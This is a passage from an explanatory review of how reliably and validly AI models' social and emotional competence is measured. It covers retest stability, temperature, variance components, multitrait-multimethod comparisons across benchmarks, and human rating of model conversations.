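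The assumption that a test measures one lasting individual is the hardest to carry over to models. Companies place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's words. One company might tell a model to be a cheerful shop assistant and another might tell it to be a reserved bank clerk. In the GPT-3.5 study, prompts that assigned a personality shifted the scores. Whether this shift counts as error depends on the claim being tested. A bank choosing a chatbot needs to know how the model behaves under the bank's own instructions, whereas a developer who claims that the model is tactful in general has to test it in many roles.

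### Why temperature 0 settles so little

Testers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model watches the woman whose project has fallen through and gives "disappointed" a probability of 55% and "relieved" 45%. At temperature 0 it answers "disappointed" every time, and retest agreement is perfect. At temperature 1, the software picks each answer in proportion to its probability, and two runs agree only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). If users talk to the model at temperature 1, a retest at temperature 0 overstates how consistent its answers will be for them.

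In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), some models produced identical output in 40 repeats, which gives a correlation of 1.00. The paper calls this "code-stability" and doesn't count it as parallel-forms reliability. Perfect agreement can also come from software that stores the first reply and returns it again. Lin knows of no major provider that does this, but a tester's own software might. Adding a unique identifier to each prompt prevents it.

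Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests in batches, and that a change in the batch can change how the software groups these additions. If two answers are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model gives.

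In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs to the same prompt about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, and a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time. Single-letter answers would probably change less often than whole sentences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation was considerable for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Answers to ambiguous social questions, where a model gives two readings similar probabilities, are therefore the most likely to change. Researchers have more control when they run a model on their own computers, but *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), which tests how well models score emotion in recorded speeches, describes its local models as deterministic only for a fixed computing environment and batch.

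### Why one model cannot have an ICC

An ICC requires lasting differences between subjects. One model is one subject, so a hundred runs of it contain no such differences. The runs might show that its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, but a tester can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how far apart different models' scores are.

Researchers publish ICCs for single models by treating something else as the subjects, usually test items or pieces of a recording. These ICCs show whether the model distinguishes between the items in the same way each time. A model that always agrees that it is helpful and always denies that it enjoys hurting people will get a high value. If two models gave the same answers as each other in every run, and those answers varied across items, both would have an ICC of 1, even though the questionnaire couldn't be used to distinguish them.

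### An example with variance components

Suppose many models take a video quiz, and their true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. Repeating the quiz with the same wording adds a standard deviation of 1 point, and rewording the questions adds 3. Squaring these gives variances of 16, 1 and 9. The reliability across runs, and across both runs and wordings, is then

$$\frac{16}{16+1} = 0.94 \qquad\qquad \frac{16}{16+1+9} = 0.62$$

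Koo and Li would call the first figure excellent and the second moderate. Averaging 100 runs of one wording raises the second figure only to 0.64, because the wording variance stays at 9. Averaging one run of each of nine wordings raises it to 0.94, because this cuts the wording variance to 1 and the run variance to about 0.1.

The right figure also depends on how wording affects the models. If a harder wording lowers every model's score by 3 points, their order stays the same as long as they all get that wording. The reliability of the ranking is still 0.94, and 0.62 applies only to claims about the level of a score. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports separate relative and absolute coefficients for this reason. But if each wording raises some models' scores and lowers others', 0.62 applies to the ranking too. A tester who used a single wording wouldn't notice this, because the effects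 of that wording would look like lasting differences between models. The apparent reliability would be (16 + 9) / 26, or 0.96.

Real data can look very different from this example. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* divided the variance in models' answers to creative tasks by source. For originality, the choice of model accounted for 41%, the prompt for 36% and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, the number of ideas, the shares were 51%, 4% and 34%. If we ignore the prompts, the reliability of a single run is about 0.80 for originality and 0.60 for fluency. Run-to-run noise can therefore be the larger problem, and testers have to measure it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured it with 10 random seeds and 30 prompt variants for each question, and estimated the spread between models separately.

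### Two stability studies from 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 repeated tests on many recent models. Both show how to carry out a repeat-test study and what can go wrong, although neither measures social competence.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires about personality, moral views and attitudes such as support for social dominance. Each model answered all 157 items five times in Chinese and five times in English, at the provider's default sampling settings. The researchers sent each item as a separate request so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

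Most models' answers were highly repeatable. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so. The ICCs for individual models treat items as subjects and include only items the model answered in all five runs. The researchers asked up to five times for a valid answer and still got none for 13% of items overall and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The retries and exclusions may both make the models look more consistent than they are.

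The study has better evidence that the models differ from one another. The researchers trained statistical classifiers on four of the runs and tested whether they could identify which model had produced each set of answers in the fifth. The classifiers were right 81% to 84% of the time when given the chosen answers, compared with 11% by chance. When they were trained on one language and tested on the other, the best results were 78% and 73%. Each model's profile therefore has some features that persist across runs and languages. But a classifier can use any pattern in the 157 answers, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the score on any particular trait is reliable.

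Shao and colleagues also tried a second version of the instructions. This was a weak test of parallel forms because the English versions differ only in phrases such as "You are now completing" and "Please complete the following". They used one version in April and the other in June, and they acknowledge that model updates could have caused some of the differences in results.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) separated variation between runs from variation between wordings more cleanly. They had models choose between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, an imaginary currency, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Each model faced each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times, and the researchers estimated the amount it treated as equal to the gamble. A model that maximizes its average payoff should switch from the gamble to the sure amount at around 10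 tokens.

The researchers measured stability across runs by the standard deviation of this estimate. To measure stability across wordings, they changed the response format and the order of the options. They also wrote 37 versions with the same information and 31 with an added sentence that shouldn't matter. Across 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, both kinds of variation generally fell with each generation, and larger models varied less than smaller ones. There were a few exceptions around GPT-5.4.

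Four current models took the reworded versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly varied. Claude Opus 5 had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens across runs, and its estimate moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the 11 choices together or separately. The figures in the paper's table measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the paper's text describes it as substantially more stable than the others.

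Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate the average payoff, which stays the same however the question is worded. Their results for realistic stories fit this explanation fairly well. When a story included a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, rewording it moved a model's choices by 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale. When the story gave no basis for deciding which consideration should come first, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24.

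Social questions mostly resemble the unsettled stories. No formula determines whether to comfort a crying colleague or leave him alone, so the near-perfect stability on gambles probably won't carry over to social tests. It didn't even carry over to larger gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it accepted about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk.

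The methods do transfer, and so does a problem that Hedge and colleagues found in people. A test can give repeatable answers and still fail to rank those who take it. When models chose on their own behalf, five of the nine had exactly the same estimate, 9.50 tokens, so an item like this can't rank those five.

### Repeated runs with sound and video

The closest study to a retest on a multimodal social task is *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026), from the research arm of the telecoms company Orange. It used 15 Polish call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received the sound and a transcript four times, at a temperature of 0.3, and rated the callers on 213 measures, including measures of emotion and engagement.

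For the measures of emotion, the average ICC of a single run was 0.78 for GPT-4o audio, 0.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On most other kinds of measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 31 of the 213 measures reached an ICC of 0.90 with all three models. The models gave nearly the same values on only 9 of those 31, so a model's values for a caller can be consistent across runs and still differ from another model's.

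These ICCs treat segments as subjects, so a low value could also mean that most callers sounded equally calm. Averaging four runs raised the three figures to 0.84, 0.70 and 0.63, but a system that responds to a caller in real time usually has only one run.

Rewording can matter on social tests too. Lin describes an experiment in which GPT-4 failed a faux pas test when asked whether a character knew something, but succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know. Apparently it had avoided committing to an answer without being certain. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that reversing the order of the answer options changed many models' answers.

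A rewording that changes the correct answer is a different question, however, so it can't be used to measure reliability. In another of Lin's examples, GPT-4's accuracy on a story about a mistaken belief fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the character's belief should change too. The failure is evidence against the model's understanding of the story rather than measurement noise.

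Changes to a video raise the same difficulty, because they often change how much information the model gets. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked models about characters' emotions in 258 videos, at temperature 0. Accuracy rose sharply when the models saw 8 frames instead of none. Larger models continued to improve up to 64 frames, while smaller ones levelled off after 16. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), however, one model's scores first rose as the rate increased from 1 frame per second towards 25, then fell below their starting level.

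Such choices can also affect rankings. With video alone, a small model that Hu and colleagues had trained for the task scored 59.3%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 59.2%. With subtitles, the larger model led by 64.7% to 60.7%. In *LabInstruct* (2026), which isn't a social benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol graded AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures. Its average grade rose from 22.6 to 35.2 when it saw 8 frames per second instead of 2, but the same three video generators scored highest at both frame rates.

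Testers could get closer to parallel forms by altering a clip without changing how much information it contains. For example, they could start sampling frames a fraction of a second later, trim a few pixels of background from every edge, or re-save the audio at the same quality. Any resulting change in how a model interprets a smile is noise.

### A protocol for retesting models

Testers should start from the claim they want to make, because it determines what they need to vary.

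| Claim | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This version scores about 75% on this quiz as written | runs, at the sampling settings users get | average and standard deviation across runs |
| It scores about 75% on questions of this kind | runs, wordings and clips | average, with an interval that reflects all three |
| One model is better than another | runs, wordings and clips, the same for both models | interval for the difference |
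| The quiz can rank models | the same, with many models | ICC for consistency, with models as subjects |
| The quiz can show which models reach a fixed standard | the same, with many models | ICC for absolute agreement, with models as subjects |
| The model can tell upset callers from calm ones | runs, on many recordings | ICC with recordings as subjects, plus accuracy |
| A company's chatbot behaves well | runs and wordings, under the company's system prompt | average and spread under that prompt |
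| The model behaves well in any role | system prompts, personas and languages as well | results for each role and the spread between roles |
| The score still holds after an update | model versions, with the same items and wordings | change between versions, with an interval |

Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the interval is narrow enough for the purpose. With the figures from the earlier example, estimating a model's average to within 1 point takes about 4 runs if the claim covers a single wording. If the claim covers other wordings too, it takes about 39 wordings with one run each.

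*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over repeats and wordings does not reduce the effect of choosing a particular temperature. For temperature, frame rate and subtitles, testers should use the settings that people will use in practice, then report how far the score moves under other reasonable settings. They should also keep the raw outputs and record the exact model version and date, so that a later tester can separate a change in the model from a change in the test.

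## Whether benchmarks for the same ability agree across models

If two video quizzes both measure emotion recognition, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Researchers can check this using only the scores of many models on both quizzes. But a high correlation isn't enough to show that both quizzes measure emotion recognition, because the scores could also agree if both quizzes are multiple choice or if the strongest models do better at everything.

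### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate an ability from the method of testing it. Researchers measure at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and correlate every score with every other. The table of correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose researchers measure emotion recognition and belief inference in a large set of models. For each ability, the models take a multiple-choice quiz and also explain in their own words what somebody feels or believes, and people rate the explanations. Each model gets four scores, so there are six pairs of scores to correlate across models. The table lists two invented sets of results.

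| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | If ability matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion quiz, emotion rating | ability | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Belief quiz, belief rating | ability | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Emotion quiz, belief quiz | format | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Emotion rating, belief rating | format | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Emotion quiz, belief rating | neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Belief quiz, emotion rating | neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |

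If models' scores depend mainly on the ability being tested, the emotion quiz will agree most closely with the emotion rating, even though the quiz has an answer key and the rating depends on human judgement. That result would support the claim that both measure emotion recognition. When scores instead depend mainly on the test format, which is called a method effect, the emotion quiz will agree most closely with the belief quiz.

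The numbers in the "ability" column are calculated by assuming that ability accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, format for 10% and noise for 30%, and that the two abilities correlate at one third. Two measures of one ability in different formats then correlate at 0.60, and the two quizzes correlate at 0.60 × ⅓ + 0.10 = 0.30. The "format" column uses 20% for ability, 50% for format and 30% for noise, with a correlation of 0.5 between the abilities.

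Retesting the models wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the retest reliability is 0.70 in both. A developer with only the two quizzes might also see their correlation of 0.60 and conclude that they measured a common social ability.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 text benchmarks, of which 17 covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concepts such as bias and refusing harmful requests. Developers often describe what their benchmarks measure in vague or inconsistent terms, so the researchers grouped the benchmarks under 11 shared concepts themselves.

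They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings of models they couldn't trust. On four, the best models scored hardly better than the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model followed the answer format. One of these had instructions to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. Correlating such scores with those from another benchmark would have shown a disagreement unrelated to ability.

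The researchers correlated the model rankings from the remaining 48 benchmarks. Except in summarisation, two benchmarks for the same capability agreed well, but no better on average than two benchmarks for different capabilities. For example, a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly or not at all, which could mean that they are poor tests or that a word like "bias" covers several things.

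The second analysis used answers to individual questions, which were available in a suitable form for 37 benchmarks. The researchers used the simplest item response equation, in which questions differ only in difficulty. They fitted it twice for each pair of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure different things, the version with separate abilities should predict better.

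They measured the improvement by AUC, the chance that the equation gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities in the equation raised AUC by 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when two reasoning benchmarks were paired. So there was no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate reasoning benchmarks from each other. The method can detect a difference between abilities, since the gain was 0.062 when benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests were paired with benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

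### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues then tested for method effects with a regression that predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and longer answers graded by an AI model. Shared format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for shared concept.

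This comparison covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Every benchmark in that group with an AI grader tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks have an AI grader, so a regression can't reliably separate the effect of testing refusal from the effect of AI grading. There is some evidence for a format effect, but only from one benchmark. Rankings on the multiple-choice refusal benchmark resembled those on other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those on the other refusal benchmarks.

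The results for bias are more convincing because the design is close to Campbell and Fiske's. Several benchmarks score racial and gender bias separately. If these were two distinct attributes, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than race and gender scores from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations between scores from the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks.

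The researchers also checked whether individual benchmarks fit better under a different concept. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A social video benchmark would fail the same check if its model rankings correlated more strongly with those on general video understanding benchmarks than with those on other social benchmarks.

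Eight of the nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and the ninth was in the same direction. All nine also held when a different AI model graded some of the answers. But the study didn't focus on social competence, and it left out multi-turn conversations and anything that people had to score, so it couldn't compare a quiz with a rated conversation.

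### The closest social studies

Nobody seems to have published a comparable matrix for multimodal social benchmarks. The closest studies use text and few models.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) had 11 people hold 200 conversations with AI models and record, turn by turn, what they felt and how they wanted the model to behave. Eleven models then tried to predict these records. In one task, a model ranked three versions of a reply by how much the person would like them. In another, it answered yes/no questions about what the person wanted the reply to do. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on the ranking task and last on the yes/no task. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two tasks was −0.36.

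Lubrano and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence consists of separable capabilities. But both tasks concern what the same person wanted from the same reply, so the result could equally mean that the two formats measure one ability inconsistently. With only 11 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.36 runs from about −0.79 to 0.31, so the true correlation could be positive. Some of the other measures varied too little between models to show agreement with any other measure. On exact recognition of emotions, for example, differences between models accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in scores.

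Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, compared nine models on 480 items in Chinese and English. They scored emotion recognition and social reasoning by accuracy, and emotional dialogue by comparing pairs of replies. GPT-5 was second on accuracy in both languages, but last in Chinese dialogue and eighth in English dialogue. In Chinese, Kimi-K2 was seventh on accuracy but second in dialogue, and in English it was sixth on accuracy but first in dialogue. The rank correlation between accuracy and dialogue, calculated from the published averages, is −0.30 in Chinese and −0.32 in English.

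Accuracy in recognizing emotions didn't guarantee good dialogue. This study can't show why, because every recognition test used an answer key and every dialogue test used comparisons, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the ability being tested. For example, GPT-5 tended to reply to upset users with structured lists of options, and raters' dislike of lists could have lowered its dialogue ratings without affecting its accuracy. To separate format from ability, researchers would also have to compare free-form explanations of emotions or write multiple-choice questions about which reply to give.

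### Questionnaires that agree with theory but not with behaviour

A matrix can also include behaviour as one of its methods. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires written for humans, on sexism, racism and moral values. They then gave them ordinary tasks that might reveal the same attitudes.

They first checked reliability. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers no more than a comparison group of 150 Americans did. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark also had little effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. But reversing the order of the options had a large effect. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers.

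The scores nevertheless correlated as theory predicts. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (correlation 0.47). Models that put more weight on authority tended to agree more with the idea that women need men's protection (0.43), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to be less hostile to women (−0.37). With only 17 models, the 95% intervals for all three correlations include zero.

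The behavioural tests had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people who were moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores had weak positive or negative correlations with the corresponding behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models with the most biased behaviour tended to have the least biased scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but described a female candidate in a letter as having a "warm and generous spirit", the kind of wording that can hurt women's chances of being hired.

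A method effect would explain both results. Developers train models to reject offensive statements, and a model with more of this training will disagree with both sexist and racist items. Scores on the two questionnaires then correlate whether or not the models have consistent attitudes. A request for a reference letter contains no offensive statement to reject, so this training would not produce the same correlation there. Jung and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though they used only one task for each attitude, and other tasks might have given different results.

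Questionnaires written for language models can have the same problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses and reported a mismatch.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a questionnaire about how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. They report that the answers generally met the usual criteria for convergent, discriminant, predictive and external validity, except that Llama 2 failed on convergent validity.

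The models were already old, but the method is the bigger problem. The researchers ran each model 500 times and treated the runs as 500 respondents. Because a model's answers hardly varied between runs, they started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. A model given a 7 for "enjoyable" will probably rate "interesting" highly too. The correlations therefore show that a model can continue a questionnaire consistently, not that it has a lasting opinion.

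"Predictive validity" in this study also means something much weaker than usual. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's stated intention to buy, but the intention was itself part of the questionnaire, and a model makes no purchases to check it against. The claim of external validity is doubtful too. Ease of use was a far stronger predictor than usefulness for the 248 people in the comparison group (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness was the stronger predictor for all four models. The two studies don't really contradict each other, since the questionnaires that Jung and colleagues used also gave the results theory predicts until the researchers looked at behaviour.

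### What counts as a population of models

Psychologists usually validate a test on hundreds of people who answer independently. The equivalent for models is much less clear, because repeated runs all come from one respondent and researchers invent the personas. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual, which is the obvious choice for comparing products. They acknowledge, however, that nobody has settled which differences between models should count as individual differences.

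It is probably best to test the models that the claim is about. A hospital choosing between five current assistants learns little from a set that includes tiny models from 2023. The choice of models can also change the result considerably. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) compared scores on different parts of a popular benchmark for models that take in images. The scores agreed much more closely among the 50 weakest models than among the 50 strongest. A study that included many weak models could therefore conclude that two social skills are the same, although they differ among the models that people use.

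Even with a suitable population, there may be too few models to estimate a correlation precisely. If researchers observe a correlation of 0.60 across nine unrelated models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.90. With 31 models, it runs from 0.31 to 0.79, and with 53, from 0.39 to 0.75. But models are seldom unrelated. Sixteen of the 17 in Jung and colleagues' study came from four developers, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods.

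### One general ability

The remaining difficulty is that some models are better than others at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that a few factors captured most of the differences between 60 models on 44 tasks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a general factor, but cites an earlier study that needed three factors.

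A general factor makes convergent validity easy to show but discriminant validity hard to show. In the invented matrix used earlier, ability accounts for 60% of the variance and format for 10%. If emotion recognition and belief inference correlate at 0.95 because larger models are better at both, two measures of the same ability still correlate at 0.60. But the two quizzes now correlate at 0.67, and scores that share neither ability nor format correlate at 0.57. The correlation of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence for the benchmark, because measures of different abilities correlate about as strongly.

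The same caution applies to multimodal benchmarks. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports that its tests of visual cognition correlate at 0.93 with a set of visual puzzles and at 0.81 with a broad test of multimodal ability. The paper treats both correlations as convergent evidence, but general ability could account for much of each. Still, multimodal benchmarks aren't all interchangeable. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) tried to predict each of 12 benchmarks for physical tasks from the other 11 and found some much easier to predict than others.

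### What better statistics can fix

Researchers can account for similarity among related models by resampling whole families. Desai and colleagues drew families at random with replacement, kept all the models in each, and recalculated the correlations many times. The spread of the results gives an interval that treats models in the same family as partly redundant. This avoids false precision, but it can't make up for having few families, and it doesn't account for similarities between models from different developers who train on much of the same text.

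Removing the general factor is also straightforward. If x and y are scores on two benchmarks and g is a measure of general ability, the correlation that remains is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose two emotion benchmarks correlate at 0.80, an emotion and a belief benchmark correlate at 0.75, and all three benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with general ability. The first two correlations are similar, but adjusting for general ability reduces them to 0.28 and 0.10. The higher adjusted correlation between the emotion benchmarks is some evidence of a distinct ability to recognise emotions.

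Desai and colleagues recommend an adjustment of this kind for future work but didn't make one. It would make the scores less reliable, because it removes true variance and leaves the noise. If each benchmark has a reliability of 0.90, the part that general ability doesn't explain has a reliability of only 0.64. Researchers would also still have to define social competence. If reading people well depends partly on general reasoning, removing general ability removes part of the skill that users care about. Two multiple-choice benchmarks may also still correlate after the adjustment because they share a format.

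Researchers can also change one model instead of comparing many. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested how techniques that improve theory-of-mind scores affect interactions with simulated and real users. It reports a significant gap between performance on story-based tests and in interaction. Size and developer can't explain a difference between two versions of the same model, so this kind of experiment needs fewer models to be informative.

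### Releasing the answers to each question

Most developers publish only total scores, which hide problems with individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also publish each question, the exact prompt, the model's response and its score. The paper presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, which includes EmoBench, a text benchmark of emotional intelligence.

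One of their analyses looked at a set of questions in the archive meant to test simple deduction, for example that Emily is afraid of mice because she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, all 240 questions in one group had the answer "sheep", and nearly all of those in another had the answer "wolf". Scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name. A video quiz could have the same fault if some models simply chose "disappointed" more often than others, and this wouldn't be visible in the total score.

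Researchers can also use item-level data to find questions that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones. Such questions may have a faulty answer key. To check whether these findings depend on one developer, researchers can repeat the analysis without its models. In a test with 122 models and 1,000 general knowledge and reasoning questions, the estimates of difficulty and quality stayed fairly stable. Shared data would also make it cheaper to validate a new benchmark. Desai and colleagues have released theirs, so a developer could run a new social benchmark on some of the same models and correlate the results with those of 56 existing benchmarks. But those data contain no human ratings of conversations, and more quiz answers can't replace them.

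Publishing questions risks contamination, since model developers could train on them. The paper's suggested safeguards include restricting access to verified researchers, keeping some questions private and delaying publication. Video adds copyright problems, and the people in a clip may not want it in a public archive. A benchmark's developers could still publish every model's answers with the scores and a code for each clip, and let researchers apply to see the clips. Researchers could then correlate the items and find suspicious ones without the clips, but they would have to watch a clip to find out what was wrong with it.

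## Assessment of models by human judges and conversation partners

People who assess a model can take part in its conversations to very different degrees. In the example of the woman whose project has been cancelled, judges might read a transcript of her telling a model about it and rate the model's tact, or they might see two possible replies and pick the better one. She might instead talk to the model herself and then rate it. Or she might use it for a month while she decides whether to look for another job, and researchers could find out how that went.

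| What the person does | What the result measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| rates a transcript or recording | how the model's conduct looks to an outsider | how it felt to the partner |
| chooses between two replies | which model's replies judges prefer | whether either reply is good enough, and what happens next |
| talks with the model | how the partner experienced the conversation | later consequences |
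| uses the model for a real purpose | whether the person ended up better off | which part of the model's conduct made the difference |

### Rating simulated and recorded conversations

The cheapest way to produce conversations for rating is to have two models talk to each other. This approach largely began with *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 40 characters and 90 scenarios. Each model plays a character with a private goal. For example, Sam has to persuade Mia to come on a trip after she has turned down his first invitation. Unlike in a static benchmark, the model's replies affect what happens next, so a pushy reply may make Mia less willing to go. People or GPT-4 then score the conversation on seven dimensions, which are averaged into an overall score. People also played against GPT-4, but only in a hard subset of the scenarios because of the cost.

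Judges who rate a model's conversations with simulated people can agree perfectly about the transcripts and still be wrong about how the model would treat a real person, if the simulated people are easier to deal with. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) summarises a study that compared simulated and real customers in retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions. Success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated models' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English than for speakers of standard American English.

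Recordings of real people avoid this problem. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues used 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a tabletop robot that can speak, turn its head and look at people. Three trained students marked where the robot made a social error or did something well, explained why, and suggested a better action for each error. They sorted their notes into seven categories, the largest of which was the mechanics of conversation, such as turn-taking and interruptions. Studies of typed replies can't measure these mechanics, so a good result in text may not carry over to a model that talks.

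When two or more students had marked the same segment, they agreed on 91% of the labels, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.76. That is good for social judgements, but it probably overstates how well independent raters would agree, because the students discussed difficult cases and checked each other's work. The figure also leaves out moments that only one student noticed. Lee and colleagues define an error as behaviour that departs from what the user wants and makes the robot seem less competent to the user, so the students had to guess what the users wanted and thought. A rating from each user after the conversation would have shown how often the students guessed right.

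The videos of the robot did not always test an AI model, because the robot ran on ChatGPT in one of the three studies that supplied them but followed a script in another.

### Choosing between two replies

Many people find it easier to say which of two replies is more tactful than to decide whether a reply deserves a 6 or a 7 for tact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparisons to rank 15 language models in *Social Arena*. They spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes on 5,702 written scenarios.

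In one scenario, Alex meets Jamie, a former colleague, in a café. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie's department is losing staff, and Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m. Two models each write what Alex thinks and what he says next. At least three annotators compare the results, choose A, B, both good or both poor, and explain their choice in writing. The majority decides, and the researchers discard the comparison if all three annotators disagree.

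The votes produce an Elo rating for each model, a system that comes from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of wins for the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The ratings only compare models with each other, so they wouldn't change if every model became more tactful by the same amount. A hospital therefore couldn't use them to decide whether even the top model is good enough for its patients.

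GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest overall, with similar scores, but the order depended on the setting. The rankings for conflicts, friendships, families and romantic relationships were each fairly consistent when the researchers split the data in half, but they agreed much less with one another. For a company choosing a model for family mediation, the family ranking is probably more useful than the overall one.

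The annotators wrote more about behaviour than about understanding, and their comments on both were mostly negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them. This is plausible, but the number of complaints doesn't measure ability, since people may find it easier to object to a clumsy remark than to a mistaken belief about what Jamie wants.

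Each model also wrote only one reply. Annotators often predicted whether a reply would repair or strengthen a relationship, but they never saw how Jamie responded, so their predictions were untested.

### How well the annotators agreed

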